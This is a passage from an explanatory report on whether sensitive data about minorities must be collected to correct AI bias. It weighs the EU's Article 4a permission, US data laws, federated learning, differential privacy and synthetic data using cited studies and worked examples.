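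EDF's most distinctive concern is that when a company collects disabled people's data in the name of bias correction, those people carry the risk while the company owns and profits from the product. A sign-language model may need videos of people's faces, bodies and signing style, and a speech recogniser may need the voices of people with atypical speech. EDF warns that without strict limits, the permission risks "turning inclusion into extraction". The deletion rule does not solve this, because the company keeps the improved model after deleting the data. How much a company may collect depends largely on what counts as "correction", which Article 4a does not define. Still, a company would struggle to justify a large general-purpose speech collection as the correction of one measured gap.

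Oversight is the weakest part of the scheme. Article 4a doesn't require anyone to approve a use of the data in advance. Data protection authorities can inspect it, and the EDPB and EDPS insist that these authorities have the leading role in inspections. But EDRi and its partners point out that systems outside the high-risk list don't have to meet most of the AI Act's other requirements, so regulators will find it harder to notice misuse. The groups also consider pseudonymisation weak protection for detailed records, because AI tools have become good at re-identifying people.

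### The case for the permission

Refusing to let organisations use sensitive data also harms people, though they are harder to see. In the supermarket example, equal treatment would put 150 of the 300 applicants with speech disabilities on the shortlist each year, if they are as well qualified as everyone else. The software shortlists 90. The audit would expose the disability of 100 people to a few staff for a limited time, while leaving the software unchanged would deny 60 people a year their chance of a job. The EDPB and EDPS accept that using sensitive data creates additional risks for the people it describes, but say that uncorrected bias may present a wider risk to everyone the system later processes.

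The case for including deployers is also strong. The software company may have tested its product on clear recordings and found no gap, but the chain's applicants may record themselves on cheap phones, and the chain may have set a pass mark that turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in shortlisting. Only the chain has the results that would show this. Under the old rule, it would have needed another exception to the ban, such as each applicant's explicit consent. LinkedIn's survey shows that a company may get few answers when it relies on people to volunteer them.

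A list of high-risk systems cannot cover every harmful one, as the EDPB and EDPS accept and the permit-scoring example illustrates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, welcomed the provision, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to extending it to all AI systems.

Some lawyers expect the permission to have less effect than either side assumes. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which relied on leaked drafts, warned against overestimating it because the conditions are so strict. A careful company may read the six conditions, see that paragraph 2 does not require it to act, and decide not to look for a bias that could then be used against it in court. EDF's fears could still prove right, because a careless company may cite the permission and collect too much. Stronger inspection would deal with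 that, but only a duty to test would make the careful company look for bias.

The rules may also change again. EDRi and its partners warned in June 2026 that a companion proposal, the Data Omnibus, could allow sensitive data to remain in AI training sets when removing it would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. This permission would be much broader because it would not depend on looking for bias.

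### What happened when American agencies could not collect the data

The United States has a longer history of keeping such data out of official files. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share personal records with one another. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people the same questions. Both laws support data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs.

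In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial groups equally. Jennifer King, Daniel Ho and colleagues, in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (2023), found that limits on collecting and sharing data had protected privacy but hindered these assessments. Many agencies had no record of the race of the people they served and no easy way to get it from an agency that did. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the two older laws stayed in place.

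American credit law takes both approaches. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants their race and report it, although applicants may decline to answer. For most other consumer loans, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbid lenders to ask. The ban was meant to prevent discrimination, but a lender can still treat borrowers unequally through dealers' discretion or a scoring formula, and then nobody has the data on race to prove it. The rules do let a lender ask in order to voluntarily test its own compliance, which is the nearest American equivalent to paragraph 2 of Article 4a.

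Despite the ban on asking about race, regulators in the Ally Bank case still included it in their analysis by estimating borrowers' race. The borrowers didn't have to face the question on a form, but they also had no chance to decline to answer or to correct a wrong guess.

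## Does federated learning spare the group from being watched?

Article 4a forbids the supermarket chain from sending its applicants' recordings to the company that could retrain the software. Federated learning might avoid obstacles like this by keeping the recordings on the chain's own computers and sharing only changes to the model. If that protected people well enough, premise 4 of the dilemma would be false, because a developer could learn from a group's records without collecting them.

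*You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) mentions two large systems that use federated learning on people's phones: the next-word suggestions in Google's Android keyboard and speaker recognition in Apple's Siri. Hospitals use the same method to train a shared model without exchanging patients' files.

### One round of training

Training consists of many rounds, and each round goes like this:

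1. A central server sends the current model to the participants, which may be phones or hospitals.
2. Each participant trains its copy for a short time on its own records.
3. It sends back an update, which lists how the training changed the numbers inside the model.
4. The server averages the updates, often giving more weight to participants with more records, and applies the average to the model.

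Federated learning keeps raw records where they are stored, but the model updates sent to the central server can reveal them. Consider a simple model that multiplies each entry in a record by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. If it takes one training step on one record, each weight changes by its entry times the model's error, and the constant changes by the error alone. Anyone who reads the update can therefore recover the whole record by dividing each weight's change by the constant's change. Larger models and larger batches of records make this harder, though not always impossible. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) lists whether to trust the central server among the questions a developer should settle before building a private system.

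Secure aggregation removes much of the need for that trust by letting the server compute the total of the updates without seeing any single one. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 10, A and C on 3, and B and C on 5, then A sends 4 + 10 + 3 = 17, B sends 7 − 10 + 5 = 2, and C sends 1 − 3 − 5 = −7. The server adds these up and gets the correct total, 12, but cannot tell what any phone contributed.

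| Who | What they can see | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever runs the server | Every update, and perhaps some records behind it | Only the total |
| A participant | Each new version of the model | No change |
| An outsider who can query the finished model | Its answers, which may allow membership inference | No change |

Adding sites' updates together hides little about each one when very few sites take part. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* describes a federation of two sites in different countries that trained a model on images from 90 patients with a rare muscle disease. In any federation of two, each site can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's.

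### A weight of 0.04

A group is just as small a minority when the data stays on people's phones. If 4 of 100 equally weighted participants come from the group, their updates have a combined weight of 0.04 in the average. Suppose those 4 would each raise a model parameter by 1, while the other 96 would each lower it by 0.1. The average change is 0.04 × 1 − 0.96 × 0.1 = −0.056, which is the wrong direction for the group. The same thing happens with pooled data, but then the developer can at least examine the group's records to see what is going wrong.

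Researchers have designed variants that give badly served participants more weight. Agnostic federated learning prepares for the worst mixture of participants that the model could face. If $L_k$ is the model's loss on participant *k* and the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, it looks for the model θ that solves

$$\min_\theta \max_\lambda \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(\theta)$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on whoever has the highest loss. q-fair federated learning is less drastic. It multiplies each participant's usual weight $p_k$ by $L_k^q$, so a developer can choose how much a high loss should count. If the loss is 0.9 for the 4 participants from the group and 0.3 for everyone else, the group's share of the total weight is:

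| q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share | 4% | 11% | 27% | 53% |

In their usual form, both methods compare participants rather than demographic groups. That works if the 4 participants are the phones of 4 group members. But if the group makes up 4% of the patients at each of 100 hospitals, every hospital has about the same loss and the weights barely change. The hospitals would then need group labels to find out whom the model is failing.

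Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, found that the groups that contributed most to a model's training were also the most vulnerable to membership inference. Their remedy is to limit those groups' influence, which is roughly the opposite of what q-fair learning does for a badly served group. On a set of face photographs, the remedy reduced the difference in risk between the most and least exposed groups from 1.19 to 0.74 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.6%.

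These differences in risk are small, and the conflict isn't inevitable. Suleymanov and colleagues sometimes found less risk when scarce groups got more weight. They suggest that the model had learned to handle those groups better in general, so its confidence on the records it had trained on stood out less.

### Clipping and noise

Federated learning and secure aggregation do nothing to stop the finished model from memorising people. For that, developers add differential privacy. It requires that for any set of possible results *S*,

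$$\Pr[\text{result in } S \mid \text{with the record}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{result in } S \mid \text{without it}] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two sides swapped. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, including one person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little. Cummings and colleagues write that many large deployments have ended up with settings that provide "little if any meaningful privacy."

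To train a network this way, a developer calculates how each record would change the model and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, which is called clipping. The developer then sums the clipped changes and adds enough random noise to hide any one of them. In a federation, the participants or the server can do the same with whole updates.

Both steps can hurt a small group. Suppose a server counts how many people a model got right, adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the count, and divides by the number of people. For 5,000 people, the noise typically shifts the average by 10/5,000, or 0.2 percentage points. For 50 people, the shift is typically 10/50, or 20 points. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) compares such noise with ordinary sampling error. If the model is right half the time, sampling error is about 0.7 points for the larger group and 7 points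 for the smaller one. The noise therefore matters little for the larger group but is nearly three times the sampling error for the smaller one.

The harm from clipping is harder to notice. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of people have the value 0, 40% have the value 1, and a program tries to learn the average, 0.4. Some popular methods automatically lower the clipping limit as most records come to need smaller changes. Once the limit is tiny, each person's record moves the estimate by the same small amount, however far the estimate is from that person's value. The 60% then outweigh the 40%, and the estimate falls to 0. Collecting equal numbers of records from each group would not necessarily solve this. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces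 unequal errors to clipping and to differences in the strength of groups' features, as well as to scarcity of data.

### Can developers reduce the uneven cost?

In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups, in tasks such as guessing sex and age from faces (recounted in Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, 2025). Later work found the effect even with small imbalances and weak privacy guarantees. A 2023 study suggested that developers could avoid it by tuning the training settings, such as the learning rate, specifically for private training.

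Demelius and colleagues tested that suggestion on six datasets with ε = 5. Private training significantly widened the accuracy gap in four of them. Tuning narrowed the gap in two of the four, and removed the added gap in only one. In an employment dataset, where they compared people with and without difficulty seeing, private training also worsened several other measures of fairness, and tuning improved none of them. Tuning can also leak some private information, because the developer has to train on the same records repeatedly.

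Changes to the training method have done better. Zhao and colleagues stopped the clipping limit from falling below a set minimum. On two image datasets, accuracy on the worst-served class was more than 10 points higher than when the limit could fall freely, and 5 points higher than with a fixed limit. The method doesn't use group labels during training, though a developer still needs some way to check which groups it has helped.

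Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, aim directly at the worst-served group, much as agnostic federated learning does. Their method draws more of each training batch from that group and adjusts the group's clipping limit, so that its members keep the same privacy guarantee as everyone else. They tested it with ε = 1 on ordinary pooled data:

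| Dataset | Worst group's accuracy, standard → new method | Average across groups, standard → new method |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, with one digit scarce | 20.4% → 75.2% | 84.8% → 86.3% |
| Celebrity photographs | 16.7% → 64.4% | 67.8% → 75.9% |
| Bank account fraud | 0.9% → 46.3% | 50.0% → 57.8% |

These are large improvements, but the last one still leaves the worst group below the 50% expected from random guessing. The method also needs a group label for every training record, and its guarantee protects everything in the record except that label, which is what needs protecting when membership is dangerous to reveal. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues add that privacy limits how much an extremely small group can contribute to any training step, though they did not run into this limit in their tests.

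A group may also lose out because its outcome is rare. In bank marketing data, Suleymanov and colleagues found that private training brought membership inference close to chance. But among customers with the less common outcome, accuracy fell by 55 percentage points for those under 25 and by 43 for everyone else, to below 5% in both cases. Private training often improved the fairness scores, but largely because the model became worse for everybody.

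Some defences leave out records that seem likely to leak, which can harm a minority more than the majority. In 2026, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* planted a test record in a set of coloured digits and measured how much the model revealed about it, as a lower bound on ε. The bound was 1.145 for a minority record and 0.043 for a majority record. The paper's own defence, which filters out risky records, therefore removed minority examples more often and lowered accuracy more for the minority.

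In federated learning, making a classifier fair under differential privacy adds error beyond what privacy and fairness each add separately. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) divides a classifier's excess error into the error from the task itself, the error from privacy, the error from fairness, and the additional error from achieving fairness privately.

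### Rare diseases in many hospitals

Federated learning has had its clearest successes with rare diseases, where patients are scarce. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on scans. They used 6,314 cases from 71 sites on six continents. Their model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target, and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour.

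Federation itself did not make the model more accurate. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* notes that training on pooled data can do equally well in ideal conditions, and that federated learning's main advantage is that it still works when hospitals cannot pool their data. Premise 3 therefore seems to have held for these patients, since records from more of them helped. The hospitals met the need for more records without building a central archive of brain scans.

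A more recent project did the same for anal cancer, which makes up about 0.3% of cancers. Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026), in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, trained models on 1,428 patients at 14 centres in Europe and Australia and tested them on 277 patients at two others. They scored each model by how often it ranked patients correctly by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

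| Outcome | One centre's data (210 patients) | Federation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Control of the cancer near its original site | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Freedom from distant spread | 0.62 | 0.79 |

*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* is closer to the dilemma, because people with HIV face stigma as well as illness. It used records of 22,234 patients from six sites in five countries in the Caribbean, Central America and South America. The federated models predicted deaths, tuberculosis and certain cancers almost as well as models trained on pooled records, and much better than models trained at single sites, though some sites benefited more than others. But everyone whose record trained these models has HIV, so membership inference would reveal a diagnosis. Keeping the records at their original sites would not prevent that.

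### Measuring a gap across phones

When the data stays on people's phones, a developer can't simply compare the model's errors by group. Juarez and Korolova designed a way to measure the gap without learning anyone's group for certain. Each phone tests the model on some of its owner's data and then prepares a report:

1. It gives the owner's true group with probability *a*, and otherwise gives the other group.
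2. If it has switched groups, it replaces the model's score with 0, so that the owner doesn't shift the other group's average in either direction.
3. It rounds the score to 1 or −1 at random, with odds that keep the average correct.
4. It keeps the rounded score with probability *b* and otherwise reverses it.

The server corrects for the randomness it knows about. If a group has *n* members and the phones reporting that group send scores $v'$, the estimate of the group's average score is

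$$\frac{\sum v'}{a(2b-1)\,n}$$

This protects people better than LinkedIn's audit does in one respect, because each phone adds noise to its answer before sending it, so nobody has to trust the company with the true answer. Juarez and Korolova calculate that with 10 million phones, the measured gap would be within one percentage point of the truth 99% of the time at ε = 1.86. With 100 million phones, ε could be as low as 0.63 for the same accuracy.

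Small groups are again the problem, and Juarez and Korolova warn that the error grows quickly for groups below 1% of users. With 20,000 phones and ε = 1, *a* and *b* are both about 0.73. If half the users belong to the group, the typical error in its average score is about 3 percentage points. If only 200 do, about 146 of them report belonging to it, but so do about 5,325 outsiders whose phones switched their group. The outsiders' random scores far outnumber the members' scores, and the typical error is about 109 points, which makes the measurement useless. Reducing the error to one point for a group that makes up 1% of users would take about 240 million phones. Google's keyboard had over a billion installs by 2018, so Google could manage that, but few other developers could.

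The 5,325 outsiders also protect the 146, because nobody can tell the two groups apart. *FedPF* (2025) describes the same difficulty in federations of hospitals, where noise that protects patients can also obscure differences between demographic groups. A very small group may have to choose between strong privacy and an accurate measurement, which it could get from a test with volunteers.

### Who still does the recording

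Federated learning changes where the data sits and who can read it. This is a considerable improvement for hospital archives, which would exist anyway. Without a central copy, a thief can't take the whole group's records from one place, and another company can't download them for a new purpose, as Microsoft and Amazon did with IBM's faces. Premise 4 is much weaker here, especially if the hospitals also use secure aggregation and a meaningful level of differential privacy.

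Federated learning only works for groups whose records already exist but are scattered. If a speech recogniser fails on people who stammer because hardly anyone has recorded them, somebody still has to make the recordings. Somebody also has to collect records on patients who avoid hospitals because they fear the immigration authorities, since training on 71 hospitals' files won't help them if none of those hospitals has a file on them.

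Federated learning may even lead to more recording on phones. A keyboard that learns from what people type has to keep some of it, at least briefly. The company decides what the phone keeps and can change that with a software update. Because the text never leaves the phone, the company may find it easier to justify keeping more. By Lyon's definition, this is still surveillance if the company routinely uses what it learns to influence or manage its users. Neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy prevents such use, since both protect individuals while allowing the company to learn about the group.

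Regulators might apply the ban on sharing to the supermarket chain's updates if the software company could reconstruct applicants' voices from them. Secure aggregation wouldn't help if the chain were the only participant, so it would need to add enough noise to make reconstruction unrealistic. With 100 recordings, that noise could easily obscure what the model was meant to learn.

Leaving the gap alone can also mean more surveillance. Juarez and Korolova point out that if a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa mistakes ordinary speech for its wake word more often in one group, it will record more of that group's private conversations and send them to the company. Recordings from a few hundred volunteers might then spare the rest of the group from accidental recording.

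## Can synthetic data stand in for real people?

Federated learning can only use records that already exist. When there are few photographs of a disease on dark skin, a developer may try to generate the missing ones. Article 4a also gives preference to synthetic data, meaning artificial examples used in place of or alongside records of real people, wherever it works. If synthetic data were good enough, a developer could correct a model's failures on a group without collecting more data from that group, and premise 4 would be false. Whether it is good enough depends mostly on where its information about the group comes from.

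### Three ways to make a record

Simulation builds examples from explicit rules. A graphics program might start with a three-dimensional head and add hair, skin texture and lighting. Whitney and Norman (2024) point out in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that the heads usually come from scans of real people. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset contains 100,000 faces derived from 511 scans, of which only 30 were of Black men and even fewer of Black women. The dataset's information about Black faces comes from those few scans and the rules its designers wrote.

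A generative model learns patterns from real records and produces new examples that follow those patterns. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) describes a face generator trained on 4 million photographs of 200,000 people. The generator's information about a group comes from the photographs of that group's members in the training set.

Editing changes a real example. Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, cut lesions out of clinical photographs and placed them on other patients' skin, often of a different tone. Neither photograph shows how the lesion would have looked on the other patient's skin. This matters because some diseases look different on different skin tones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, give the example of psoriasis, which is salmon pink on light skin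 but often greyish or violet on darker skin. Pasting a pink patch onto dark skin would train a model to look for the wrong colour.

Editing programs also change things they were supposed to leave alone. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used one to try to change only the apparent sex of people in 720 celebrity photographs. After five annotators checked the results, only 230 were usable. The program also tended to remove women's make-up.

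### Twenty patients become two thousand

Suppose a clinic has photographs of 20 dark-skinned patients with a certain disease. Twelve have raised lesions and eight have flat ones. There is also a blistering form, which affects 5% of dark-skinned patients, but none of the 20 has it. This is quite likely to happen. If a form affects a share *f* of patients, the chance that a random sample of *n* patients contains no case of it is

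$$(1-f)^n$$

which is 36% here.

The clinic trains a generator on the 20 photographs and produces 2,000 new ones. About 1,200 show raised lesions, 800 show flat ones and none shows blisters. Among 2,000 real patients, about 100 would have blisters. A classifier trained on the generated images might recognise every raised and flat lesion but miss every blister. It would then find the disease in 100% of the generated images but only 95% of real patients.

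The larger number also creates false precision. Eight flat cases out of 20 is 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Treating the 2,000 images as 2,000 patients would shrink the calculated margin to about 2 points, even though the clinic has learned nothing new about how common flat lesions are.

The generated images can include the blistering form only if information about it comes from somewhere else. The clinic could start with a generator already trained on millions of other pictures, some of which show blisters on light skin. An optical model of how pigment absorbs light could help predict the blisters' colour on dark skin. A dermatologist could describe the form or reject pictures that look wrong. Li and colleagues use expert judgement in roughly this way, by steering their generator towards images that match physicians' preferences.

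Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, tested how well data from other groups can substitute for data from a missing one. Their chest X-ray generator represents age, sex and race separately, so that it can combine them in ways absent from its training data. They removed 16 combinations from the training data, such as Asian men over 80, and then generated X-rays for those combinations. Two radiologists, who did not know where each image came from, rated the generated X-rays 4.17 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.92 for real ones.

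This does get around the limit, but it assumes that the missing combination has no features of its own. That assumption may be reasonable for the chest of an 80-year-old Asian man, since the training data included other old people and other Asian men. It would fail for psoriasis if every example of the disease came from light skin.

### Generated medical images

The best-known early success came from Google DeepMind. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) created training images with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise 27 skin conditions using these images and labelled American photographs. In the hardest version, the labelled set contained at most 100 photographs of the sex with fewer examples. When tested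 on photographs from Australia, the classifier was 63.5% better at detecting high-risk conditions such as melanoma than one trained without generated images, and the gap between the sexes was 7.5 times smaller.

But the generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from the Australian collection, and the sex that was scarce in the American training set was over-represented in the Australian test. So it had probably trained on photographs of many real people from that group. The method usefully saved doctors the work of diagnosing them, but it still used their pictures.

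In the chest X-ray experiment, Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 X-rays from one collection and tested on another, using no images from the test population in training. Generated images raised the average diagnostic score on the second collection by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. This is good evidence that generated images can make a model fairer at a new hospital. It is weaker evidence about scarce groups, because a collection that large must include many men and women.

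Carrión and Norouzi started with much less data, 656 photographs of skin lesions. They produced 266,136 synthetic images, some by transplanting lesions and others with generators fine-tuned on as few as ten examples of a disease. They then trained classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and tested the classifiers on held-out real photographs.

| Training data | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin | All |
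|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| Transplanted lesions and healthy skin | 82.1% | 78.4% | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| Images from the fine-tuned generators | 86.3% | 82.5% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| All synthetic images | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

A classifier trained only on synthetic images was more accurate than one trained on the real photographs they came from, and further training on those photographs raised its overall accuracy to 90.9%. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served skin tones shrank from 15 points to 5. Part of the gap closed because accuracy on dark skin fell, though that drop may be due to chance, since each round of testing included only about 41 dark-skinned patients. For diseases with only one or two original photographs, the classifier got five of six cases right, which is encouraging, but six cases are far too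 few to rely on.

Several studies find that synthetic images work best when a model trains on them before training on real ones. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training on generated X-rays first and real ones afterwards improved both accuracy and fairness across five international datasets.

When Li and colleagues showed experts a real and a generated skin image and asked which better matched the features of the disease, the experts chose the generated one 85% of the time. For brain scans, they chose it only 25% of the time. Ktena and colleagues suggest a reason for the skin result. Their generated images looked like textbook cases, whereas experts could confidently identify melanoma in only 5 of more than 15,000 real training photographs. Clear examples are good for training, but a generator that favours them will under-represent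 patients whose disease looks unusual, including some the model was already failing. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) calls the clinical validity of synthetic images for diverse skin "largely unverified".

### Generated faces

Face recognition is the field where synthetic data has come closest to replacing real people. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 synthetic datasets. Recognisers trained on the best of them scored 95.67% on standard tests, compared with 94.70% for those trained on CASIA-WebFace, a 2014 dataset of about half a million real photographs.

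CASIA-WebFace is a modest baseline, though. *Vec2Face+* reports that a recogniser trained on 12 million of its generated faces scored 94.93%, slightly better than one trained on CASIA-WebFace. A recogniser trained directly on the 4 million real photographs used to train the generator scored 97.23%, so the generated images were less useful for training even though there were three times as many of them.

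Average scores also conceal large differences. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* compares a face recogniser trained on half a million generated faces with one trained on the half million real faces in CASIA-WebFace. The two scored within a point of each other on the standard tests, but the results were very different on two tests designed to compare demographic groups. The table shows how often each recogniser correctly matched two photographs of the same person, at a setting where it wrongly matched 10% of pairs showing different people.

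| Group | BA-test, real → generated | BFW, real → generated |
|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 98.8% → 92.7% | 89.5% → 66.2% |
| Asian women | 99.3% → 82.2% | 91.6% → 65.0% |
| Indian men | 99.1% → 93.8% | 92.7% → 76.1% |
| Indian women | 99.8% → 94.0% | 94.6% → 77.5% |
| Black men | 99.6% → 94.2% | 92.7% → 72.1% |
| Black women | 98.9% → 93.1% | 92.2% → 70.2% |
| White men | 99.7% → 93.0% | 93.6% → 72.2% |
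| White women | 99.8% → 94.9% | 92.1% → 71.9% |

Every group lost accuracy with generated faces, and Asian women lost the most on both tests. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 1 point on BA-test and 5 points on BFW with real faces, but about 13 points on both tests with generated faces. By contrast, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey, credits synthetic faces with compelling advantages for reducing demographic bias. The advantage seems to depend on how the developer makes the faces.

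In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) balanced their synthetic dataset by age, race and gender. Accuracy on BFW then differed by 0.043 between groups, compared with 0.068 and 0.087 for two other synthetic datasets. However, overall accuracy on the standard tests was lower, and they did not compare the result with real faces. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), artificially blurred training faces made recognisers more accurate on poor-quality pictures but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups, and African faces remained the hardest to match.

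A synthetic data generator's design can leave out some people, such as identical twins. To keep invented people distinct, developers usually require each new face to differ from all the others, so their datasets contain no twins and few close relatives. *Vec2Face+* tested recognisers trained on 11 synthetic datasets on twins. Ten did no better than chance, and the other scored 50.15%. The recogniser trained on 4 million real photographs scored 64.2%.

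### How rare cases disappear

Even a generator trained on a rare case may fail to reproduce it. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much of the variety in real chest X-rays their generated ones covered. They defined a neighbourhood around each real image, based on its ten most similar real images, and counted the neighbourhoods that contained a generated image. Their generator covered 13.9% of them, and the two generators they compared it with covered 9.9% and 8.4%.

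When Karpukhin and colleagues generated 28,000 identities, they found that the faces that looked too much alike mostly had combinations of age and race that were rare in the training photographs. They removed many of these near-duplicates, which made the dataset more varied but less evenly balanced by age.

The problem gets worse when developers train a new generator on the output of an old one. Suppose 1 training image in 1,000 shows an unusual variant, and the generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. The developer draws 1,000 images from it and trains the next generator on those alone. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 shows the variant, in which case later generators can't recover it. After five rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 73%. Actual generators also produce typical images too often, so they would probably lose the variant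 sooner. Keeping the original records in every round prevents this, but requires keeping real people's data.

When a rare case does survive, it can expose the person it came from. If one of the clinic's 20 patients had had blisters, about 100 of the 2,000 generated images would have been variations on that patient, perhaps with the same scar or tattoo. Ktena and colleagues decline to call their images anonymous, because other researchers have shown that diffusion models can reproduce training pictures. Karpukhin and colleagues also claim no formal privacy guarantee. They measured the average distance between their generated faces and the nearest real ones, but a few people can remain recognisable even when that average looks safe. *Vec2Face+* is stricter and deletes any generated face that is too similar to a real person in the training set. If that person has unusual features, this removes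 the images that would have helped a recogniser with faces like theirs.

Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee but has a similar drawback, because a form of disease known from a single patient can then hardly affect the generator's output. A generator that would almost never produce blisters without that patient's data will still almost never produce them when the data is included. Suleymanov and colleagues cite research in which differentially private synthetic data preserved overall accuracy but often made results less fair for minorities.

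### Diversity-washing and consent

Whitney and Norman make two charges against synthetic data. They call the first diversity-washing, or answering a valid criticism of a dataset with superficial diversity. One of them had used commercial software to generate faces for an evaluation of face recognition. The software was set to vary race at random, and the faces seemed diverse at first glance. But most were white, because the software had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women.

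Karpukhin and colleagues later found the same problem when they asked a leading image generator for 1,000 faces, first with a general description and then with descriptions that cycled through ages, races and genders. The second set was far better balanced, but its faces were more alike. A company could truthfully report the improved balance even though its data had become less varied.

A dataset balanced by skin tone can still rest on the doubtful assumption that the mix of diagnoses is the same across skin tones. In *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, Kabir (2026) released 10,000 generated images of lesions on medium and dark skin. Their mix of diagnoses follows that of the original dataset, which had few darker-skinned patients. The images may be useful for experiments, but they can't show which lesions darker-skinned patients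 actually have.

Whitney and Norman also argue that synthetic data lets companies get around consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete models trained on data they had collected deceptively. To do this, it has to trace the model back to the data. If a company trains a generator on people's photographs, uses it to make new faces and trains a recogniser on those faces, the recogniser is much harder to trace back to the photographs. The people in them may never learn that their pictures were used, and so may never have the chance to object.

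Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that synthetic faces eliminate consent violations. Their case against existing practice is strong. Of 16 real face datasets they list, ten are no longer available from their makers, and old copies of withdrawn datasets often still circulate. A generated dataset can circulate without spreading anyone's actual photograph. But they also say that an ethical generator should use either no real data or only data from people who agreed. By that standard, a generator trained on scraped photographs still violates consent, even though the faces it produces are invented.

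The charge is weaker against simulation. A company could realistically find 511 people, explain the project, pay them and get their consent to a scan, which it could never do for 100,000. It could also scan 300 Black women instead of fewer than 30 and keep the project manageable. Whitney and Norman themselves suggest that communities could create synthetic data to represent their own members. That would give a group some control over how it appears, although its members would still have to supply the scans, recordings or expert knowledge.

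### Invented people for training, real people for testing

Mistakes in synthetic training data matter less if someone later tests the model on real people, because the test can reveal them. But when the test data is synthetic, its mistakes distort the result. If the clinic used its generator for both training and testing, both sets of images would lack blisters, and the classifier would get a perfect score.

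Tests on artificial data can be misleading, as Jung and colleagues' work with edited faces shows. They trained a program to recognise blond hair, adding edited copies of the photographs to the training set. The added copies reduced how often changing a person's apparent sex changed the program's answer, from 10.3% of the time to 4.7%. But on real photographs, the difference in error rates between men and women fell only from 47.1 to 44.7 percentage points. Jung and colleagues suggest that such programs may rely on features like hair length, which differ between real men and women but which the edits leave unchanged.

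There is one serious piece of evidence that synthetic data can stand in for real people. Ibrahim and colleagues used generated X-rays to estimate how well an existing classifier worked for rare combinations of age, sex and race, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine rarest combinations had only 6 to 47 real test images each. Estimates from those images were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.023 for estimates from generated images. For the nine most common combinations, real images gave better estimates, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038.

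So a good generator can give a better estimate than a tiny real sample. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested only one classifier, and they could confirm the result only because they had a larger set of real X-rays. A developer without such a set couldn't tell whether the generator's estimate was good or badly wrong. The usual margin of error wouldn't help, because it shrinks as the developer generates more images and doesn't account for the generator's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that final validation still needs real patients.

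The number of real people depends on how accurate the model is and how precise the answer has to be. If the model is right for a share *p* of the group, and the developer wants a margin of error *m* with 95% confidence, the sample needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

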